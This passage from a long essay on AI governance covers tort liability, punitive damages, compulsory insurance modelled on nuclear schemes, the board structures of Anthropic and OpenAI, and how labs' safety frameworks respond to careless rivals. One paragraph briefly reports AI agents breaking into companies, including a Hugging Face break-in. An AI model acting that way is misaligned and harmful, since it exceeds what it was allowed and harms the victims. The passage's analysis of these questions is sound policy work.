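The award in this example is 2,500 times the victims' losses, and US courts would almost certainly reject it today. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. In 2007 it added that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harm to people outside the case, which is close to what Weil wants them to do. With an award of nine times the compensation, the fix would save the developer $2 million.

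Weil accepts that current law falls short. In his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he calls his remedies much more controversial than his account of existing law. He says that most critics doubt either the catastrophic risk or the politics of the proposal, and that few who accept the risk dispute the reasoning.

The award also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If a jury put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the award would fall to $5 billion. The fix would then save the developer only about $50 million, so the developer would turn it down. Weil would have experts testify about the risk a reasonable developer should have seen at the time. Experts on AI disagree by much more than a factor of ten, so two juries could reach very different figures for the same accident. But a regulator deciding how strict to make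 a safety rule faces the same uncertainty, and has to act before any accident has provided evidence.

#### What if developers prevent only the small accidents?

Suppose a $10 million patch would prevent the $20 million accident but do nothing about the catastrophe. Under the $50 billion award, the patch would save the developer $1 billion in expected damages, so the developer would buy it and ignore the $300 million fix. The catastrophe would remain just as likely, and the world would lose the warning that the smaller accident would have given.

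Weil recognises this danger and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the small accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk. In this example the cheapest measure is the patch, which would not reduce that risk, so the court should award no punitive damages. That removes the incentive to hide the problem, but also the incentive to pay for the real fix. The proposal therefore works best when the same measure prevents both kinds of accident, as more honest training might in the drug trial. It does little about dangers that give no warning.

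#### Proving what caused the harm

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they still have to prove causation. If someone used a chatbot to help make a pathogen, investigators might never learn which model was involved. Even if they did, the developer could argue that the criminal was responsible. Weil's approach helps a little, because a small incident is easier to investigate than a pandemic. For example, a failed attack might leave a suspect, a laptop and a record of the conversation.

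Some critics also think that liability works too late. In an article for the website Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, the risk that developers impose on other people. The threat of damages can also influence a company long before an accident, unless the company is overconfident that none will happen.

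### How insurance brings the cost forward

Compulsory insurance could help with developers' overconfidence, because the insurer's estimate of the risk determines the price. Weil now includes it in his proposal and would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

Suppose a developer must insure against $10 billion of harm to outsiders, and the insurer puts the chance of a claim for the full amount at 1 in 1,000 a year. The premium would be at least $10 million a year, and because it is due this year, even a short-termist manager would have to take it into account. If a safeguard costing $3 million a year halved the risk, the premium would fall by about $5 million, so buying it would increase this year's profits.

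Insurance premiums can reward safety only if the insurer can tell how safe each developer is. If it can't, it will charge careful and careless companies the same price, and the insurance may make both less careful by covering their losses. A large excess, the amount the company pays on any claim before the insurer pays the rest, would preserve some of the incentive to be careful.

Companies would also need insurance for the punitive damages Weil proposes, because few could pay a $50 billion award. Several states, including California and New York, generally don't let companies insure against punitive damages, so their laws would have to change.

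#### Why is the risk so hard to price?

Insurers usually set premiums from past claims, but they have none for catastrophes. Five developers would have a 95 per cent chance of operating for ten years without a disaster if each one's yearly risk were 1 in 1,000, and a 99.5 per cent chance if it were 1 in 10,000. A clean record would therefore barely help an insurer choose between these two risks, even though the higher risk implies a premium of $10 million and the lower a premium of $1 million.

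AI models also change much faster than houses or cars, so insurers may learn little about this year's model from last year's claims. Thousands of businesses may use the same model, so a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Factory fires are easier to insure because they rarely happen at many factories at the same time.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that insurers already price some risks that are hard to model, such as terrorism. They add that competition may not push premiums too low, because insurers know about the "winner's curse", in which the company that most underestimates a risk offers the lowest price and gets the business. This is less reassuring for catastrophes that would bankrupt the insurer, because the insurer is then judgment-proof too and may not care much about underpricing the risk.

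### How the nuclear industry insures itself

The US faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when it wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants but insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now runs until the end of 2065. Plant owners accept responsibility for harm to the public and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. In return, the law limits what they have to pay. The table shows the limits for large reactors, as given in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

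| Source of money | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the plant | $500 million |
| Shared payments after the accident | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 per cent | The same owners, up to $7.9 million more per reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

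A nuclear plant with one reactor paid an average of about $1.1 million for its private insurance in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is about $1 a year for every $450 of cover against an accident that will probably never happen.

The American nuclear insurance scheme has paid victims quickly. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced money to families who had left their homes. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, far less than the $140 million of private cover then available. No American nuclear accident has yet needed the scheme's shared payments.

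Damage from a much larger accident could exceed the limits on liability. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. In a similar American accident, the industry would owe at most $47.8 billion, the combined limit for three reactors. Critics call this cap a subsidy because it shields owners from some of the cost of the worst accidents. Supporters say that victims get a reliable source of compensation, and the industry still considers the cap essential for building new reactors.

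The shared payments also do little to make an owner more careful at its own plant. An accident there would cost it at most $165.9 million per reactor in shared payments, the same as an accident at another owner's plant. The owner bears only about 1 per cent of the pool's cost. The pool mainly encourages owners to watch each other, though they have other reasons to be careful at their own plants, such as the risk of losing the reactor.

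Farquhar and colleagues object that owners don't have to set aside the money in advance. If a major accident also led the government to close other reactors, some owners might be unable to pay. They suggest catastrophe bonds as a safer alternative. Investors put up the money in advance, earn interest on it, and lose it if a disaster happens.

An AI version of the nuclear pool could make each developer bear more of the cost, since there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. Five developers would each have to promise more than $3 billion to match the nuclear pool's size. The AI pool would still cover only 0.3 per cent of a $5 trillion disaster, so it would mainly help pay for smaller ones.

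Congress would also have to avoid a loophole for small companies. A reactor below 100 megawatts needs no more than $74 million of insurance and is exempt from the shared payments. The government would cover further damage until the total reached $560 million, the limit on liability. That may be reasonable if a small reactor can do only limited damage, but a small AI company could have a very dangerous model. Weil's plan to base the insurance on a model's capabilities fits AI better than a rule based on company size.

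### What will insurers cover for AI?

Insurers have been most willing to cover AI failures that they can measure. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected. For example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 per cent in tests to 85 per cent, the policy could cover a resulting claim. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. These policies can reward better testing, but mostly for failures that customers already have good reason to care about.

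Other insurers tried to limit their exposure. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. One exclusion proposed by WR Berkley would have applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans at that point to use its exclusions. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI.

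Developers have struggled to buy enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for less than 0.01% of a $5 trillion disaster.

These decisions suggest that a law requiring billions of dollars of catastrophe cover would fail unless the government capped insurers' losses or provided some of the cover itself. They aren't good evidence that AI is too dangerous to sell, because an insurer may refuse a modest risk that it can't estimate or that could produce too many claims at once.

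### Charging laboratories for dangerous research

Farquhar and colleagues proposed a similar approach for biology in 2017. Their main example is research on H5N1 bird flu, which often kills the people it infects. In 2012, scientists published experiments that made the virus spread through the air between mammals. Supporters thought the work would improve surveillance and vaccines, while opponents feared that an accident or misuse could start a pandemic. The government paused funding for some of this research and commissioned a study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which quantified the risks of accidents but could describe the benefits only in words.

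Farquhar and colleagues therefore want risk experts to price only the danger. Funders would add that price to the project's cost and judge its scientific value as they do now. Suppose an experiment costs $2 million and has a one in a million chance of starting a $10 trillion pandemic. The expected harm is $10 million, so the funder should treat it as a $12 million project. If the scientists could answer the same question using a weakened virus with a one in 100 million chance of causing a pandemic, the full cost would be only $2.1 million. This would give them a strong reason to choose the safer method without a ban on the other one.

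Laboratories could pay for the danger in two ways:

- **Compulsory insurance.** A law would make laboratories strictly liable for accidents and require them to insure. Insurers would have a financial reason to estimate the risk accurately and to lower premiums for safer equipment.
- **A charge set by the government.** Official assessors would estimate the expected harm, and the laboratory would pay that amount to a public body before starting work.

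Insurance depends less on politics, but insurers might refuse to cover catastrophic risks. When Farquhar and colleagues wrote, no working market existed for this insurance, and claims from a global pandemic would have bankrupted even the largest insurers. Farquhar and colleagues suggest capping liability and perhaps using public money to develop risk models.

A charge is better suited than liability to deliberate misuse. If a terrorist used a method from a published paper, victims would struggle to prove that the laboratory was liable, but the laboratory would already have paid for that risk. This matters because Gryphon Scientific judged the risk from misuse to be at least as large as the risk from accidents. But laboratories would have an incentive to lobby the assessors for a lower charge, and an assessor loses nothing by underestimating a risk.

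Universities would need larger grants to cover either cost. Farquhar and colleagues argue that society already pays this cost, unpredictably, whenever an escaped disease harms the public. Their proposal would make it visible to the people who decide which experiments to run.

### The law in late 2026

The US has no liability scheme for AI like the one for nuclear power, so most victims would have to rely on ordinary lawsuits. Prosecutors can't easily use the main federal hacking law when AI agents break into a company, because they have to prove that someone knowingly entered without permission. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department official, who wouldn't consider such a charge under current law. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, thinks only the first developer could honestly say it didn't know its agents might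 do this. Other experts want the Federal Trade Commission to fine developers for unfair or deceptive practices.

The evidence against a developer can be unusually good when the developer is open about an incident. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the detailed accounts of the Hugging Face break-in, they would read like a criminal confession. A developer's lawyers might therefore advise it to publish less about future incidents.

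Congress is considering the draft SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders. The EU already adopted a directive in 2024, which member countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It doesn't require people harmed by defective software, including AI, to prove carelessness. A court can also presume that the software was defective, or that the defect contributed to the harm, if the technology makes this too difficult to prove. But the directive mainly covers personal injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help a company that lost business in a cyberattack.

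The White House has tried to make companies more willing to report attacks. In October 2026, its AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). On 12 November, it discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, could report attacks without fear of legal consequences (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, 2026).

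The task force recommended that regulators give at least 12 months of flexibility to companies that voluntarily report weaknesses and incidents in good faith. It also asked for simpler reporting rules and for infrastructure operators to have more protection from punishment, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

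Accounts differ on who would receive leniency. The newsletter says it would go to companies affected by AI-driven attacks, while LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) says it would go to AI companies whose models carry out the attacks. Leniency for AI developers would weaken their incentive to spend on safety, because it would remove one of the few penalties they face. Leniency for a hospital that reports an attack wouldn't reduce the risk to the developer of the attacking model, and might even expose that developer. In either case, the recommendations concern regulators, so they wouldn't stop victims from suing.

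On 7 December, Bloomberg reported that President Trump was sending agencies a memo giving them 12 months to find ways to limit liability for people and companies that voluntarily report weaknesses or incidents. An official said that companies would still be responsible for repairing the damage and preventing another incident (정, 2026, *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*).

If a company loses more by reporting an accident than by hiding it, higher damages will lead to more secrecy as well as more care. Farquhar and colleagues raised the same concern about laboratories, and suggested that the law could forbid insurers to raise a laboratory's premium after it reports an accident. But insurers need information about accidents and near misses to price a risk with so little history. One solution would be to collect the reports anonymously, so that insurers could adjust the price for everyone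 doing similar work without singling out the company that reported the accident.

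## Can ownership and board structure protect long-run aims?

Liability and insurance make harm expensive for a company's owners. Another approach is to put people in charge who want to prevent harm even when doing so costs the owners money. The $1 billion safeguard described earlier would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm but save the owners only $0.4 billion. Could the company's directors buy it anyway?

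Directors of an ordinary American company could probably defend a safeguard in court. Many large companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts expect directors to work for the shareholders but rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it. If the directors argued that the safeguard would protect the company's reputation, a judge would almost certainly accept that. Directors get into trouble mainly when they admit to putting someone else's interests ahead of the shareholders'. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, the classified-ads site, because its founders had adopted it to protect the site's community-minded culture rather than to benefit shareholders.

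Shareholders can also sue directors who ignore safety altogether. In 2015, contaminated Blue Bell ice cream killed three people, and Delaware's Supreme Court later let a shareholder's lawsuit go ahead because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Boeing's directors settled a similar suit over the 737 MAX for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. But these suits recover only the company's losses, which would not include most of the harm from a catastrophe. They therefore encourage directors to protect the company rather than the public.

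### What does a public benefit corporation add?

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI's business became one in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

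The directors of such a company could buy the $1 billion safeguard and openly say that they were doing it for strangers. The law therefore protects directors who want to be careful, but it does much less to make other directors careful, because it doesn't set how much weight each interest should get. A Delaware court will uphold any informed and disinterested decision as long as some person of sound judgment would have approved it.

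Only shareholders can sue to enforce the purpose, not the people it is meant to protect. They must own 2 per cent of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, 2 per cent or $2 million worth, whichever is less. In a private company worth $1 trillion, a 2 per cent stake would be worth $20 billion. Once the company is listed, a charity could buy enough shares to sue, but it would still have to persuade a court that the balance the directors struck was indefensible.

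A public benefit corporation must also report to its shareholders on its purpose at least every two years. Anthropic plans to report annually, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust that elects most of the company's board. Such a report could help outsiders spot a broken promise, but the company chooses how to measure its success.

### Who controls Anthropic?

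The power to choose the directors matters more than the wording of their duties. Anthropic has split that power between a trust and its founders. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Financial stake | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | Yes | At most 49.9% of general votes |
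| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of general votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders' 50.1 per cent of the votes lets them choose the other three. Public investors can therefore be outvoted every time, even if they all agree. The founders keep this majority however many new shares the company issues, and could keep it after giving away 98 per cent of their shares. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent.

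The founders' control ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Until then, if a majority of them can't agree on a vote, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that after the founders' control ends, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with only about a third of the board up for election each year. That should make it harder for a hostile investor to take over quickly.

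The trust's power has no end date. The trust has seats for five trustees, who own no shares in Anthropic and elect their own successors. In October 2026, four of the seats were filled, by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four is best known for work on AI safety, so they depend on others to explain the technical evidence.

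There are also doubts about the trustees' independence. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he had been lenient to get the job. But trustees who can hope for a well-paid job at the company later aren't completely free of financial interest. Barring them from joining it for several years after they leave the trust would solve this with few drawbacks.

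#### The trust has been slow to use its power

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 essay, includes a timetable under which the trust would elect three of the board's five members by November 2024. The trust's appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when Anthropic announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. They lost that majority the next month, when one of them resigned. The trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the company's charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie.

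The trustees could have filled the seat at any time, so they may have left it empty because they expected no dispute. But finding a suitable director takes a while, and a disagreement about a release might have to be settled within days.

#### Can the founders remove the trust?

When Anthropic first described the trust's rules, a large enough majority of shareholders could change them without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls this power a kind of failsafe to protect shareholders and explains that the required majority would grow over time.

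All seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders would now have to agree to dissolve the trust, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), so any one co-founder can block a dissolution that outside investors want. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could still act together to neutralise the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model. Mowshowitz reads the filing the same way.

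The trust therefore protects the mission well against impatient outside shareholders and against a minority of founders who change their minds. It offers much less protection if all the founders and most of the staff want to release a model that the trustees think is dangerous.

Outsiders would also struggle to enforce the trust's rules. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that investors who want to enforce the trust agreement must hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting shares for a year before suing and throughout the case. At a company worth over $1 trillion, that would take tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but they are the parties most likely to breach it.

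### Who could stop a profitable release?

The easiest way to judge a structure like this is to ask who can stop a profitable release, what they know, and what they would lose by stopping it. The table applies these questions to Anthropic, using Sharma's account of its release rules and NPR's figures for what its staff own.

| Who | Power to stop a release | Information | Personal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
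| The chief executive, with the Responsible Scaling Officer | They normally decide whether the risks are acceptable | Full access to test results | The chief executive owns more than $20 billion of shares |
| The board | It can overrule or replace the chief executive | Mostly what managers provide | Large for the two founders on it, smaller for most others |
| The trust | It can replace most directors, and must approve some risk reports | Mostly what the company provides | No shares to lose |
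| Public shareholders | Almost none | Public filings | Their shares may fall |
| Employees | They can object, resign or warn others | Often excellent | An average of $44 million of shares each |

The trustees have the least to lose by saying no, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing denies them any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The trust's ability to block important decisions, described in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), is therefore mainly indirect. Trustees who objected to a release would usually have to persuade the directors they had appointed, or replace them.

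As an important exception, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic wants to go ahead with a model mainly because rivals' models already create similar risks and its own adds relatively little. This extra check is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument very tempting. But the rule is part of a policy that Anthropic wrote and has rewritten before.

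A board safety committee can give directors better information. Anthropic's consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both are experienced, but neither is an AI researcher, and Narasimhan runs one of the world's largest drug companies. A committee like this would be much stronger if it could hire its own testers and if safety staff reported to it directly, because managers who wanted a release could no longer filter the evidence.

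#### How much would a delay cost?

Sharma suggests that before boards approve a launch, they ask the finance chief to work out what a 90-day delay would cost. Otherwise they may discover during a crisis that the company can't afford to wait.

Anthropic could afford a delay. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the share sale and its revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Losing a whole quarter's revenue would equal 13 per cent of that cash, and the actual loss would be smaller because its existing models would keep selling.

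Managers can make a delay of several years almost impossible by signing large spending commitments, even if they never vote against a delay. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. That is more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company needs rapid growth to pay for it.

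### Did going public make Anthropic less careful?

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, and another $26 billion from a private sale. Critics fear that the new shareholders will push the company to take risks. Tallarita told NPR that if a safety decision hurts profits, "the stock price will react" and investors will have reasons to pressure the company.

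Investors can't apply that pressure by voting, since the founders have a majority of the votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the aim was to insulate them from outside shareholders. But a falling share price would hurt the people who do have power. Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the sale, so a 10 per cent fall would cost a founder at least $2 billion. The 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, so the same fall would cost them an average of $4.4 million each. They owned valuable shares before the sale, but now they can sell some of them and see the price every day.

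The founders' pledges reduce the effect on their own wealth. A founder who has promised to give away 80 per cent would personally lose $400 million of that $2 billion. The rest would come out of future donations, which may matter to the founder just as much.

Amodei argues that the sale strengthened the company's finances and its resolve. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said on the first day of trading. There is a good argument for this, since shareholders who lose patience can sell to someone else but can't take back the $81.3 billion. OpenAI, which has delayed its plans to go public, may still have to impress investors before each new funding round.

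Going public also forced Anthropic to disclose more. On 7 October, loops complained that the trust agreement was secret. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic filed it with the regulator, which is how outsiders learned about the 10 per cent rule. A listed company must also publish quarterly results, and investors can sue if it misleads them about its safety.

Disclosure and permanent capital are advantages, but quarterly reporting tempts companies to cut useful spending that investors can't see, a problem well documented at other listed companies. The founders' votes protect them from being fired for resisting that temptation but don't ensure that they resist, and it is much too early to tell whether they will. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that several prominent people in AI safety had broken with the company by the time of the sale. Their main complaint is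 that Anthropic is building dangerous AI so quickly, which it was already doing as a private company.

### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. It needed far more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors formally had complete control. Most owned no shares, and their duty was to humanity.

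On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid" with it. The board gave the public and staff few details. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

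The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they hadn't secured the support they needed to keep him out. Either the staff or the main investor could leave them in charge of an empty company. The directors also seem to have been badly informed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

However, the crisis didn't directly test whether a board can stop a dangerous release. An outside law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded that the board acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Staff might respond differently to directors who published clear evidence of danger. At Anthropic, where many employees are worried about AI, staff could even threaten to resign en masse if managers ignored the trustees. But the average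 employee there also has $44 million at stake, so trustees would be unwise to count on this.

#### OpenAI's structure now

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Former employees and others objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to intervene because the nonprofit is a charity. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge, and completed the restructuring that October. The business became a public benefit corporation, investors received ordinary shares with no cap on their profits, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company.

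The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. Its safety and security committee can stop a release, which is a more direct power than Anthropic's trustees have. The company also agreed with the attorneys general that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. Public officials can enforce these terms in court, so enforcement does not depend on shareholders.

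The foundation is less independent. When the new structure took effect, nearly all of its directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to supervise. The foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion, so a release that raised the company's value by 1 per cent would bring it another $1.3 billion for good causes. Anthropic's trust gains nothing from such a rise. A committee that could stop a release directly and whose members had no financial interest in it would probably work better than either arrangement.

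### Bonuses, whistleblowers and the Windfall Clause

Some companies try to change what executives want by linking their pay to safety. This is difficult because a bonus has to depend on something the company can measure, and a bonus based on frequent small accidents may do nothing to prevent a rare catastrophe. The drilling company Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the oil rig that exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people. It still paid its executives safety bonuses for that year because it had counted incidents across all its rigs and concluded that its safety record was its best ever. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to the victims' families.

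Safety bonuses are also small next to the founders' shares. If a risky launch raised Anthropic's share price by 1 per cent, a founder with $20 billion of shares would gain $200 million. A $10 million bonus for waiting would offset only a twentieth of that. A company could require founders to keep their shares for ten years, which would give them a reason to avoid slow-moving disasters that would ruin the company, but wouldn't make them care about harm to people outside it.

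Whistleblowers can inform people who have the power to stop a release. For years, departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused in 2024, expecting to lose shares that he said made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the policy after it became public, and he kept his shares. California has since banned large developers from punishing staff in safety roles who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and it requires these developers to provide an anonymous channel for internal reports.

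Legal protections for employees who report safety problems are inexpensive, and they help inform trustees and safety committees, which can act only on what they know. Employees are often the first to see a problem. But the law can't compensate them for a fall in the value of their own shares, or make a board act on a warning.

In 2020, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and several colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding promise to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI. For example, a company might promise half of its yearly profits above $1 trillion. Because such profits are unlikely, the promise costs the company almost nothing when it is made, so a board might agree to it more readily than to giving away money the company already has.

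The clause gives nobody the power to stop a release, but it could make a race less intense by shrinking the prize. In Gan's main case, where three labs race, each lab accepts a month's delay only if the delay removes at least 8.3 per cent of the hazard. If every lab gave away half the prize and didn't value what it gave away, that threshold would fall to about 5.8 per cent, still far above the 0.25 per cent under a common rule. A founder who wants to win to fund good causes would race just as hard as before.

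OpenAI's cap on profits was a promise of the same kind. It lasted six years, and OpenAI dropped it when it needed far more money from investors. Companies may make such promises most readily when they are least likely to have to keep them. Anthropic has gone further by putting about 5 per cent of its shares into its own Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth $88 billion at the closing price on the first day of trading. A company is less likely to go back on its commitment once the fund holds the shares, but such a fund spreads the benefits of AI without making AI safer.

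### A careful company still has rivals

Trustees who own no shares could lead a company to buy the $1 billion safeguard, because they lose nothing when it spends the owners' money on protecting strangers. Competition is harder for them to deal with. Suppose releasing a new model adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, but if the company holds back, its customers will move to a careless rival whose model adds 2 points. Trustees who cared only about humanity would approve the release. If every company's trustees thought their rivals were the careless ones, they could all approve releases that none of them would want without rivals.

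Amodei has promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's models are safe. But Mowshowitz interprets the company's filing to mean that it won't slow frontier AI development on its own. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, and wants any broader slowdown to cover the whole industry. In the filing, it also warns investors that it could lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. Its trustees would therefore have to weigh a long delay against the chance that a less careful company takes the lead.

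## Can companies hold back by pledge or agreement?

A company that worries about careless rivals can publish a promise about how it will respond to them. Most leading AI developers have done this in a safety framework, a type of policy that Anthropic introduced in 2023. Such promises are harder to keep when a competitor releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all revised what they say about that case.

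### What the safety frameworks promise

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model that had crossed a danger threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. A footnote added that if another developer crossed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, but would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

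OpenAI gave a similar exception a section of its own in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can lower its safeguards in an area such as biology once it has rigorously confirmed that a rival has released a highly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must also meet three conditions:

- The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
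- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's, and it shares information to back this up.

OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards can prevent less harm once the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. In May 2026, the company said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

Google applies the same reasoning to its ordinary decisions. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), it judges whether the risk of misuse is acceptable partly by what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are just as capable and have few safeguards, Google's release probably adds little danger. In an earlier version, Google also warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. By April 2026, it had dropped that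 warning from the framework's introduction, though it still argues that some safeguards work for society only if every relevant company adopts them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, rewritten in February 2026, separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but securing the most advanced models against theft by the most capable governments is only a recommendation for the industry.

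Under the new policy, a model is "highly capable" if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or would help double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic firmly promises to delay such a model in only two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every rival with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

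Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where a promise is most needed. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but that does not commit it to pausing. Anthropic revised the policy three times between the February rewrite and the end of May, but announced no major change to these promises.

| Company | What it will do if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards |
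|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keep a core set of safeguards, without promising to delay |
| OpenAI | Possibly weaken its safeguards, while keeping them stronger than the rival's |
| Google | Possibly accept more risk of misuse, because its own model adds less danger |

#### What is wrong with matching a careless rival?

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's exception as soon as it appeared. The main danger is that several companies could each make a reasonable adjustment and together end up with low standards. Suppose three companies have safeguards that score 80 out of 100, and a fourth releases a similar model with safeguards that score 40. If the three only had to stay ahead of the fourth, they could all drop to 41. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent large cuts, but it protects less as other companies make the world more dangerous, because each cut then looks small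 by comparison.

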